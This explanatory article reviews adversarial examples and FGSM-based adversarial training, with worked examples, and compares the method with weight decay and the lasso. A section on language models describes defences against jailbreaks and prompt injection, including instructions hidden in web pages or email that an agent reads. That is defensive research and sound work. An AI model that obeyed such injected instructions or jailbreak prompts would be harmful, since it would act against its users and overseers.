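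One step can still work because FGSM uses the gradient only for a direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images. Like FGSM, it takes a single step along the sign of an input gradient, but to raise the network's confidence rather than its loss. ODIN's step of 0.357 levels was usually too long for the linear prediction to hold. The network's score still moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images, though typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

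The accuracy of the linear approximation does matter for DeepFool, a second method they tested, because it moves the image just past the point where the approximation puts the nearest class boundary. If the approximation were right, the first step would always change the label. In four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. But the median first step was only 0.06 to 0.13 levels, depending on the classifier. An FGSM step of one level is many times longer, so it can produce much less than the predicted change and still cross the boundary.

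The earlier paper *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) supports the assumption of local linearity with plots of nearly straight class boundaries around CIFAR-10 images. These plots show where the predicted class changes, but not how steeply the scores rise between the image and the boundary, so they are compatible with poor linear predictions.

The measurements are harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear patches in networks trained to resist attack. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Humayun and colleagues found that resistance increases late in training while the boundaries between patches become sparser near the data. In both cases the more robust networks had fewer bends.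 But in tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, training a network to resist attacks left the length of the linear region almost unchanged and instead made the predicted response much smaller.

### Is linearity enough by itself?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the εmn argument. The shift caused by the attack grows with the number of inputs, but so does the original score w·x, if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The attack is then no stronger relative to the score. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives 51 times as many inputs. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it fail on 99% of the digits, they needed a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, either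 change is about 0.16 per pixel.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, defended a corrected form of the dimension argument. Before training, a network's weights normally have a typical size m that shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of inputs. Substituting m = 1/√n into εmn gives an FGSM shift of ε√n, which grows with √n rather than n. For MNIST with ε = 0.25, this shift is 7 and the typical random shift is 0.25, so the ratio is still 28. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root growth for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments, it continued after training but weakened as regularisation became stronger.

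The two results can both be right. Enlarging a digit makes many near-copies of each pixel, and if the weights repeat in the same pattern, the original image's score grows along with the attack's effect. With small weights of mixed sign, the contributions of an ordinary image largely cancel, but those of an FGSM change do not. Tanay and Griffin had also regularised their classifier heavily (they mention that less regularisation would have given fewer errors), and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the effect of dimension fade under heavy regularisation.

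Tanay and Griffin's other objection is more damaging. They built a linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. Pushing an image to the class boundary turns its right half grey, which a person would also call halfway between the classes. So linearity alone does not determine whether adversarial examples exist, even with 10,000 inputs.

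Their own explanation concerns the angle of the class boundary. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images hardly vary, which brings it very close to all of them but barely affects test accuracy, because almost no images lie far out in that direction. In one of their calculations, the variance of the images is a million times smaller along one direction than along another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. In experiments with linear classifiers, the boundary tilted most when regularisation was weakest. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt.

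### Patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They distinguished robust features, such as the shape of an ear, from non-robust features, which also predict the label but which a small change to the input can reverse. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that predicts the label, so a network learns both kinds, and an attack works by altering the non-robust ones.

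They tested this with a strange training set:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and choose another label, say "cat".
2. Use 100 small gradient steps to alter the image slightly until an ordinary network calls it a cat.
3. Store the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

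The new network learned something useful from the altered images, which suggests that the alterations were not meaningless quirks of the first network. With new labels chosen at random, it got 63.3% of the ordinary test images right, where guessing would give 10%. When every image in a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer, it still got 43.7% right. Training on the original images gave 95.3%.

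This is strong evidence that adversarial changes contain real information about the classes. It also gives another explanation of why the same changes fool different networks, which is that the networks have learned the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that FGSM's success supports the linear explanation but considered that explanation insufficient. Some adversarial examples lie where the linear approximation fails, and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

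The argument from features also has limits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are and proposes measuring this across different kinds of training. Ilyas and colleagues themselves point out that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful, so non-robust features are not the only source of adversarial examples.

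Networks with random weights are another counterexample, because they have not learned any features. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that such networks are mostly linear over large regions, and uses this to prove that one step is enough to fool most of them. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. The two explanations are still compatible, because a trained network can respond to a fragile pattern, while near-linearity makes that pattern easy to alter with one gradient step.

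It is less clear how far these proofs apply after training. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that in a network called ConvNeXt-T, the linear prediction held for 13.2 brightness levels before training but only 0.12 after. In ResNet-50, a different design, the range fell only from 0.26 to 0.15. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a small MNIST network, the linear approximation, measured by direction alone, held about as far after training as before in the most sensitive directions and several times further in the least sensitive ones.

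A newer proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, so that changing one feature disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and the image network ResNet18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. It also states that no explanation has yet won wide acceptance. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this proposal with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In Elimadi's account, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to share the same neurons.

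## What does the training objective say, and what happens in one training step?

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples by combining the loss on each training input with the loss on the adversarial version of that input generated by FGSM.

### The mixed objective

For each training example, they minimised this mixture of two losses:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

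Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate that the same letter stood for earlier. (The 2014 paper leaves out the last y, which looks like a slip. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, print the formula with the label in both terms.)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged input. The second is the loss, with the same weights, on the input that FGSM produces. The second term uses the label y twice, first in the gradient that determines which way each pixel moves, and then as the answer the network should still give after the pixels have moved.

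Using the old label for the new image assumes that a change of size ε doesn't alter what the image shows. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to active learning, in which a person labels new inputs selected by the model, but here a simple rule copies the original image's label. If ε were large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the network would be trained on a wrong label.

Setting α = 1 or ε = 0 gives ordinary training. Setting α = 0 trains on altered inputs only. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 in every experiment. It was their first guess, it worked well enough, and they did not try other values.

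The second term can keep training the network after the first has almost vanished, because FGSM takes a full-sized step however small the input gradient is. This extra learning signal still fades once the network classifies the altered image correctly and confidently, so Nøkland (2015) slightly overstates the case in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* when he argues that the signal disappears only if the input gradient is exactly zero.

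### One step of the algorithm

Training works on small batches of examples. One step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs x with their labels y, run the network forwards and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation all the way to the input. This gives the gradient with respect to the weights and the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Climb: compute x′ = x + ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)) for each input, with the weights fixed.
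4. Run the network forwards and backwards again, on x′ with the old labels, to get another gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Descend: average the two weight gradients, using α and 1 − α, and move the weights a small step against the result.
6. Discard x′ and take the next batch.

The three-pixel classifier from the earlier example illustrates one training step. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the image is (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) with the label +1, and ε is 0.25. The learning rate is 1, and the offset b stays at 0.

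The unchanged image, (0.3, 0.1, 0.4), scores 0.7, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is −0.332 times the image. FGSM changes the image to (0.05, 0.35, 0.15), which scores −0.175 and has a gradient of −0.544 times the altered image. The training step subtracts half of each gradient from the weights, which adds 0.166 · (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) + 0.272 · (0.05, 0.35, 0.15), or about (0.063, 0.112, 0.107), to them.

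The table compares this update with ordinary training and with training on the altered image alone. The worst-case score is the score after a new FGSM attack on the new weights.

| Update | Weights | Score of the unchanged image | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 0.5) | 0.700 | −0.175 |
| Ordinary (α = 1) | (2.100, −0.967, 0.633) | 0.786 | −0.139 |
| Mixed (α = 0.5) | (2.063, −0.888, 0.607) | 0.773 | −0.117 |
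| Altered image only (α = 0) | (2.027, −0.810, 0.582) | 0.760 | −0.095 |

Every update raises the model's scores on both the unchanged image and the altered one, but the model still misclassifies the altered image after a single step. Compared with the ordinary update, the mixed update raises the score slightly less on the unchanged image and more on the altered one.

The gap between the two scores is the damage FGSM can do. For this classifier, it equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which starts at 0.875. Ordinary training increases the gap to 0.925, the mixed update increases it only to 0.890, and training on the altered image alone reduces it to 0.855.

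Most of the difference comes from the second pixel, which the attack brightens from 0.1 to 0.35. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its pixel's brightness, so the ordinary update changes the second pixel's weight by only 0.033, while the mixed update changes it by 0.112.

The two images also contribute unequally to the update, even though α is 0.5. The factors 0.332 and 0.544 are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the wrong label, so the image with the higher probability of error has more influence.

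### Why the examples must be new each time

Adversarial examples become outdated as the weights change, so Goodfellow and colleagues remade theirs continually.

In a linear classifier, the worst corner of the box stays the same until a weight changes sign. If training repeated the mixed update on the three-pixel image but kept reusing the first altered copy, the second weight would become positive at the eleventh update. Brightening the second pixel would then help the classifier, so the stored copy would no longer be the worst corner.

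In a deep network, a single update can change the signs of many pixel derivatives, so stored examples can go out of date much sooner. In Nøkland's geometric description, training on an altered image pushes the class boundary away from the original image in one direction. The next time that image comes up, the nearest part of the boundary may lie in a different direction.

### What the weight update leaves out

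The altered image x′ depends on the weights because the input gradient does. The full derivative of the second term with respect to the weights would therefore include both the change in the loss with x′ held fixed and the change caused by x′ moving as the weights change.

The sign function removes the second part. It is constant except for a jump at zero, so its derivative is zero or undefined. Gradient descent therefore treats x′ as fixed data, and the update ignores how the attack will change with the new weights.

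The computed gradient does not account for how the attack changes with the weights. This makes no difference in the three-pixel example, where a small change to the weights leaves all their signs unchanged. In a deep network, some pixel derivatives may be close to zero, and a small change to the weights can reverse the attack's effect on those pixels' values.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried differentiable perturbations, either adding a scaled copy of the gradient or rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient. Training could then account for how the perturbation changes with the model's parameters, but the regularising effect was much weaker. They suggested that these examples might be easier to resist. The experiment changed both the kind of perturbation and whether training differentiates through it, so we can't tell from the result whether differentiating through the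 perturbation helps or hurts.

### Three recipes

Nøkland dropped the first term of the objective and trained only on the altered images x′, using each unchanged image just to compute the input gradient. On MNIST, Nøkland set ε to 0.08, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25. The error on the unchanged training images still fell to zero, although the weights were never updated on those images directly.

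The extra forward and backward pass made each epoch (one pass through the training set) take roughly 70% longer. The increase was probably below 100% because an epoch includes work that the attack doesn't repeat, such as updating the weights. The 2014 mixture and Nøkland's method need the same number of passes, but only the 2014 mixture uses the weight gradient from the unchanged images.

Kurakin and colleagues needed a recipe that would work on ImageNet. They took batches of 32 images and replaced 16 with adversarial versions, so each image appeared in a batch either unchanged or altered but never both. The loss was

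Loss = (Σ J on unchanged images + λ · Σ J on altered images) / ((m − k) + λk)

where m = 32 is the batch size, k = 16 is the number of altered images and λ = 0.3 is the weight of each altered image relative to an unchanged one. Altered images therefore carried 4.8/20.8 of the total weight, or about 23%. In the 2014 formula, that would correspond to an α of about 0.77.

They mixed the two kinds of image in each batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the batch. They found the mixing important for success, probably because batches of only one kind would give different averages from batches of the other. They settled on half because a larger share of altered images did not significantly improve accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by up to another percentage point.

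They also drew a new ε for every image, because a network trained with one fixed ε became resistant only to changes of that size. The values ranged from 0 to 16 brightness levels, with smaller values more common. For most runs they replaced FGSM with a one-step method that changes each image to make the network's least likely label more likely. They trained on only unchanged images for the first 10,000 steps, mainly so that many experiments could start from the same partly trained network.

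| Recipe | What the weights learn from | Share of the loss weight on altered images | ε | Pairs of passes for 32 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Unchanged images | 0% | none | 32 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Both versions of every image | 50% | Fixed, 0.25 on MNIST | 64 |
| Nøkland | Altered images | 100% | Fixed, 0.08 on MNIST | 64 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 unchanged and 16 altered images | 23% | Random, up to 16/255 | 48 |

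These recipes differ in several ways at once and were tested on different networks and datasets, so their results don't show which value of α is best.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

The same method can perturb the output of a hidden layer, since backpropagation already computes a gradient there. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbing hidden layers helped most, but they used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within a fixed range.

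Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they perturbed the activations (the outputs of the hidden units), networks with unbounded units learned to make those activations very large, which weakened the perturbation's effect. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and offsets that feed a hidden layer by 100 and dividing the weights that leave it by 100 does not change the function the network computes. But a change of 0.25 to that layer's activations then has only a hundredth of its former effect. The training loss falls without the network learning anything useful about images. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it was usually better to perturb only the input, whose scale the network cannot change.

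In a model whose units saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. If activations are unbounded, a network can make an added perturbation relatively small by increasing them. Rotating the activations instead prevents this, because the size of a rotation grows with the activations. Goodfellow et al. trained maxout networks this way, but it regularised them much less than adding perturbations to the input did.

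Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy got their best results with hidden-layer perturbations when they left the final hidden layer unperturbed. Only one layer follows the final hidden layer, and it just computes weighted sums and converts them to probabilities. It has little capacity to learn to resist perturbations of its input, because it cannot learn a function that stays flat around each training example and still separates the classes. As expected, they found that perturbing the final hidden layer led to underfitting, meaning poor performance even on the training data.

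Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa found a way to perturb hidden layers without an extra pass. Their method stores the signs of the gradients at each block of layers during backpropagation, then adds ε times those signs to the activations of the next batch. The size of ε at each layer depends on the range of the gradients there.

The perturbation added to each image therefore comes from an earlier image, usually with a different label. The researchers argue that it pushes each image towards a wrong class. The formula doesn't obviously do that, because adding this gradient raises the loss on the earlier image's label, which by itself would move the activations away from that label. Still, a trained network misclassified many images when they applied these perturbations, while random perturbations of the same strength left the two classes they plotted easy to separate.

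### Text and word embeddings

Text raises a more basic problem, because a word cannot change by a small amount such as 0.007. Models usually represent a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's position, and no small change to this list gives another word. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore perturbed the word embeddings, the lists of real numbers that a network first converts words into.

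Miyato and colleagues used the normalised gradient with a Euclidean limit on the change to the whole text, and they added the ordinary and adversarial losses with equal weight. Because the embeddings are trainable, they could have grown so large that the perturbation had little effect, as the unbounded hidden units did. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled the embeddings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the vocabulary, counting frequent words more heavily.

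The normalised gradient is differentiable in principle, so their training could have accounted for how the perturbation changes with the model's parameters. They still chose to treat the perturbation as a constant, which happens automatically with the sign function.

For word embeddings, the method was presented only as a regulariser, not as a defence. A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, and an attacker who can only type text presumably has no access to the embeddings.

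### Language models since 2024

Developers of large language models have since used embedding perturbations as a defence, mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. The obvious alternative, searching for jailbreaks in real text and training on them, is very slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that one standard search, GCG, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack.

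They perturbed the embeddings of the prompt instead. Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request, δ the perturbation, s a safe refusal and h a harmful reply. Let v be an ordinary prompt and u a good answer to it. Their method, called CAT, minimises

−log p(s | e + δ) + log p(h | e + δ) − log p(u | v)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under attack. The last term corresponds to the unchanged inputs in the 2014 objective, but it uses different prompts instead of unperturbed versions of the attacked ones. Earlier work found that without such a term, a model can learn to refuse everything. The attack is targeted, since it chooses δ to make h as likely as possible.

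Xhonneux and colleagues took ten gradient steps for each attack, yet their whole training run used 299 times less compute than an earlier method based on GCG. The resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text, although Miyato and colleagues had not expected training on embedding perturbations to have this effect.

Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They proved an upper limit on the error of a simplified transformer with linear attention when the original input is attacked. The limit gets lower as the perturbations allowed during training get larger. This is only indirect evidence about real transformers, but it shows that resistance can carry over from embeddings to inputs.

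Their experiments used batches of 64, with 8 attacked prompts and 56 ordinary ones, and only 60 weight updates. CAT reduced the success rate of GCG against the Vicuna-7B model from 84.6% to 12.6%. It also made the model less useful. A judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model in 37% of comparisons, down from 77%. Fu and Wang added a penalty on uneven stretching by the embedding matrix, which raised this share to 65%, with a GCG success rate of 16.4%.

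*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with attacks in real text. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) keep the attack unchanged but no longer weight the adversarial losses equally. Each example's weight grows exponentially with its loss, so the examples with the highest loss dominate the update. With one base method on Mistral-7B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44% to 21%.

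Latent adversarial training perturbs activations deeper in the model. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes it as the method of Goodfellow and colleagues adapted to a model's internal representations. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) write the objective as the ordinary loss plus a weighted loss under the worst perturbation of a hidden layer, which is almost the 2014 formula. They search for that perturbation with 8 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard multi-step attack that returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

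Those 8 steps account for about two-thirds of the computation. He and colleagues reduced this by computing the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then applying the result to the full model. They also trained only a small correction to the activations instead of all the weights. Together these changes reduced the computation per step by about 30%, but made the model somewhat less resistant to attack. The correction was generally ineffective in the late layers. The 2014 work had similar trouble with the final hidden layer, though there the layer was being attacked rather than trained.

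Two other papers from 2026 give full settings for latent adversarial training. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* perturbs four layers spread through the model, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* perturbs the embeddings and three later layers.

| Source | What the attack perturbs | Gradient steps per attack | Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|
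| Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 10 | 0.05 to 0.1 of the average embedding size |
| Fu and Wang | Token embeddings | 10 | 0.05 per token |
| He and colleagues | One hidden layer | 8 | not given |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Four hidden layers | 8 | 2.0 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and three hidden layers | 16 | 6.0 |

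The limits cannot be compared because activations differ in scale between layers and models, but the step counts can. All of these methods take more than one step, whereas FGSM takes only one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses no attack gradient and instead trains with random perturbations of selected hidden layers.

Some researchers have gone back to attacks in real text. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. For each training example, another language model proposes and refines injected instructions, and training uses the strongest of 240 attempts. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers published the training set for reuse. In their study, models trained on these stored attacks, without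 generating new ones, still had attack success rates at least 2.5 times lower. Old adversarial examples can therefore keep much of their value, even though they no longer target the current weights.

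## In what sense is the added loss a regulariser?

Weight decay adds a visible penalty to the objective, whereas the mixed objective looks like a plain average of two losses. Rearranging it brings out the penalty. Write η for the FGSM change to the input x, and leave θ and y out of the notation. Then

αJ(x) + (1 − α)J(x + η) = J(x) + (1 − α)[J(x + η) − J(x)]

The bracket is the amount by which FGSM raises the loss. Minimising the right-hand side therefore means keeping both the ordinary loss and this rise small, so the extra term favours models whose loss FGSM raises only a little. Only experiments can show whether this helps on new data. On MNIST, it reduced the test error slightly.

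### A penalty on the input gradient

To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε · Σᵢ|gᵢ|, as the derivation of the method showed. The sum is called the L1 norm of the input gradient, ‖∇x J‖₁, so the mixed objective is approximately

J(x) + (1 − α)ε‖∇x J(x)‖₁

The second term is large when small changes to the pixels change the loss a lot. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 and ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which makes the term's coefficient 0.125.

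The three-pixel classifier gives one example of how accurate this approximation is. Its loss on the unchanged image is 0.403, and the absolute derivatives add up to 1.161, so the estimate is 0.403 + 0.125 · 1.161 = 0.548. The exact value is 0.594, the average of the loss before the attack (0.403) and after it (0.784).

The gap of about 0.045 comes from curvature. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) gets steeper as the score s falls. FGSM moves the score from 0.7 to −0.175, where the tangent at 0.7 is well below the curve. The next term in the Taylor expansion is half the second derivative times the square of the change in the score, ½ · 0.222 · 0.875² = 0.085. The mixed objective includes half of this term, which brings the estimate to 0.591. The term grows with the square of ε, so the linear approximation improves quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.025, the linear estimate is 0.4177 and the exact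 value is 0.4181.

In a deep network, the estimate can be too low or too high. The usual loss is a convex function of the scores, so the estimate is too low wherever the scores are linear in the pixels. But the scores are not linear everywhere, and in the ODIN tests they typically changed by much less than predicted.

### The exact form for logistic regression

Logistic regression needs no approximation. Its input gradient is a positive number times −y · w, so the FGSM change is −εy · sign(w). After the attack, the label times the score is

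y(w·(x − εy · sign(w)) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

because w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights and y² = 1. The loss on the altered input is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

In the three-pixel example, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.875 and the score is 0.7, which gives log(1 + e^0.175) = 0.784, as before.

Goodfellow and colleagues printed a slightly different formula, with y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b) inside the exponential, so that the label y also multiplies the penalty. The two formulas agree when y = +1, but when y = −1 the printed one contains −ε‖w‖₁ where it should contain +ε‖w‖₁.

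Reversing the signs of the three weights, to give (−2, 1, −0.5), and changing the image's label to −1 shows the effect. The two changes cancel, so the loss is still 0.403 before the attack and 0.784 after it. But the printed formula gives 0.188 for the loss after the attack, which is lower than the loss without one. Minimising the printed formula would encourage large weights on every example with the label −1.

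The error comes from the statement, just before the formula, that the gradient's sign is −sign(w), which is true only for y = +1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, pointed out the missing label and corrected the formula. A more general theorem in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) confirms the correction. The mistake probably affected only the printed formula, because an attack that pushed every digit along −sign(w) would have helped the classifier on one of its two classes, so the error rate could not have reached the reported 99%.

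### A penalty that can fade

L1 weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The adversarial loss contains the same norm, but inside the exponential, where its effect depends on how well the model classifies each example. Let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The adversarial loss pulls each weight towards zero with a strength of ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m). With ε‖w‖₁ at 0.875, as in the three-pixel example, this gives:

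| Margin m | Loss before the attack | Loss after the attack | Pull on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confident and wrong) | 5.007 | 5.878 | 0.249 |
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.784 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.113 | 0.027 |
| 6 (confident and right) | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

L1 weight decay with λ = 0.25 would pull with a strength of 0.25 in every row. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the most important difference between the two methods. They described weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training, because it continues at full strength even when every example has a good margin.

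Larger weights alone do not make the penalty fade, because ‖w‖₁ grows along with the margin. The margin must exceed ε‖w‖₁, which is true exactly when no change of up to ε per pixel can flip the label. The three-pixel image fails this condition because changes of just over 0.2 per pixel flip its label. Multiplying the weights by ten reduces its ordinary loss from 0.403 to 0.001 but raises its adversarial loss from 0.784 to 1.910. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty might never fade, and that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

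With more than two labels, L1 weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do. It adds up the absolute weights for all the labels, as if the attacker could change each score separately, but a single change to the image affects them all. In the earlier classifier with labels A, B and C, darkening both pixels raises the score of C but lowers that of B. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the overestimate to be even greater in a deep network with many hidden units.

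### The comparison with weight decay

Goodfellow and colleagues gave brief experimental evidence for this. Maxout networks trained well on MNIST with adversarial examples at ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck with an error above 5% on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but had no regularising benefit.

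The hundredfold difference between ε = 0.25 and the weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 is not very informative, because the two numbers multiply different quantities. The weight decay coefficient multiplies a sum over the weights leading into every unit of the first layer, whereas ε multiplies the derivatives of a single loss. The more useful result is that none of the smaller weight decay coefficients helped.

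Galloway and colleagues found this evidence weak. It consisted of one training error from one trial, reported without the network's depth or the length of training, and it was unclear whether the network had also trained on adversarial examples. No one had tried weight decay on the logistic regression model that motivated the argument, either.

They also proposed comparing adversarial training with weight decay geometrically, which is simplest with a Euclidean limit ε on the attack. If d is the distance from an input to the class boundary, positive on the correct side, the margin is ‖w‖₂ · d, and training on worst-case inputs changes it to ‖w‖₂ · (d − ε). Adversarial training therefore shifts every example towards the wrong side by ε. Weight decay instead reduces ‖w‖₂, which stretches the loss curve so that even correctly classified examples keep contributing to the loss. Too much weight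 decay makes a model underfit, while too large an ε puts all the examples on the wrong side and makes training unstable.

To test this, they went back to classifying MNIST 3s and 7s with logistic regression:

| Training | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the 2014 result) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 weight decay, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
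| L1 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

Here L2 weight decay is the ordinary kind, based on the Euclidean size of the weights. These results show that weight decay can do much more against FGSM than the 2014 experiment suggested, at some cost in clean accuracy. Still, at about the same clean error, training on FGSM examples did better. (The coefficient for both random starts was 3.25, which is not directly comparable with ε. If it multiplied ‖w‖₁ as in the formula above, the best weights would all be zero, so the program presumably scaled it differently.)

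Galloway and colleagues nevertheless preferred weight decay, because it helped against more kinds of change. An attacker could reduce the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance by setting a few pixels to full brightness, at the positions of its largest and smallest weights. A classifier with ordinary training withstood this attack but not FGSM, while one trained with L2 weight decay resisted both reasonably well. Adversarial training failed altogether when ε was raised to 0.5.

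They also disputed that the penalty switches off by itself. In their runs at ε = 0.25, most examples had small or negative margins for much of training, so the penalty acted almost like ordinary L1 weight decay. By shrinking the weights, it also shrank the margins, and this kept the penalty strong.

This result is compatible with the 2014 argument, because the penalty can fade only on examples that are still classified correctly after the attack, and a linear classifier cannot keep many digits far enough from its boundary for that. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with enough hidden units can keep its output constant around each training example and still separate the classes, although training may not find such a function.

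Adversarial training and weight decay also work together. On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on PGD examples, with and without L2 weight decay. Weight decay usually improved accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points under 20-step attacks of up to about 16 brightness levels.

### Linear regression and the lasso

Linear regression makes it possible to say precisely when adversarial training matches an older regulariser. The model predicts a number y, and its loss is the square of the error e = y − w·x. The worst change within a max norm of ε moves the prediction further from y by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

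(|e| + ε‖w‖₁)² = e² + 2ε|e| · ‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

The lasso, a standard statistical method, minimises the average of e² plus λ‖w‖₁ and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The middle term of the adversarial loss also contains ‖w‖₁, but multiplied by the size of the error, so the penalty is weaker on examples the model fits well, as in logistic regression.

Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same weights under three conditions: every y is positive, every input feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its target y. Then no error is negative, so the average of |e| is the average of y − w·x. Because the features average zero, this equals the average of y, which is a constant. The middle term becomes a constant times ‖w‖₁, as in the lasso, and the last term only affects which λ corresponds to which ε.

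They compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements for each. The weights from adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso as the strength of regularisation varied. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had already reported that max-norm adversarial training sets many weights to zero.

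The lasso and adversarial training differ when a model has more weights than training examples. In the simplest case, there is one example, with x = 1 and y = 1, and one weight w. The lasso minimises (1 − w)² + λw, and the best weight is 1 − λ/2 (for λ up to 2), so any positive λ pulls the weight below 1, the value that fits the example exactly. For w between 0 and 1, adversarial training minimises (1 − w + εw)². If ε is less than 1, the minimum is at w = 1, where the model still fits the example exactly. If ε is greater than 1, the best weight jumps to 0.

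Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version of this. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, one can compute a threshold for ε from the data. When ε is at or below this threshold, adversarial training fits all the training data exactly, including any random errors in y, and finds an exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₁. Such a small ε still regularises the model, but only by selecting among exact fits, whereas weight decay can also prevent an exact fit.

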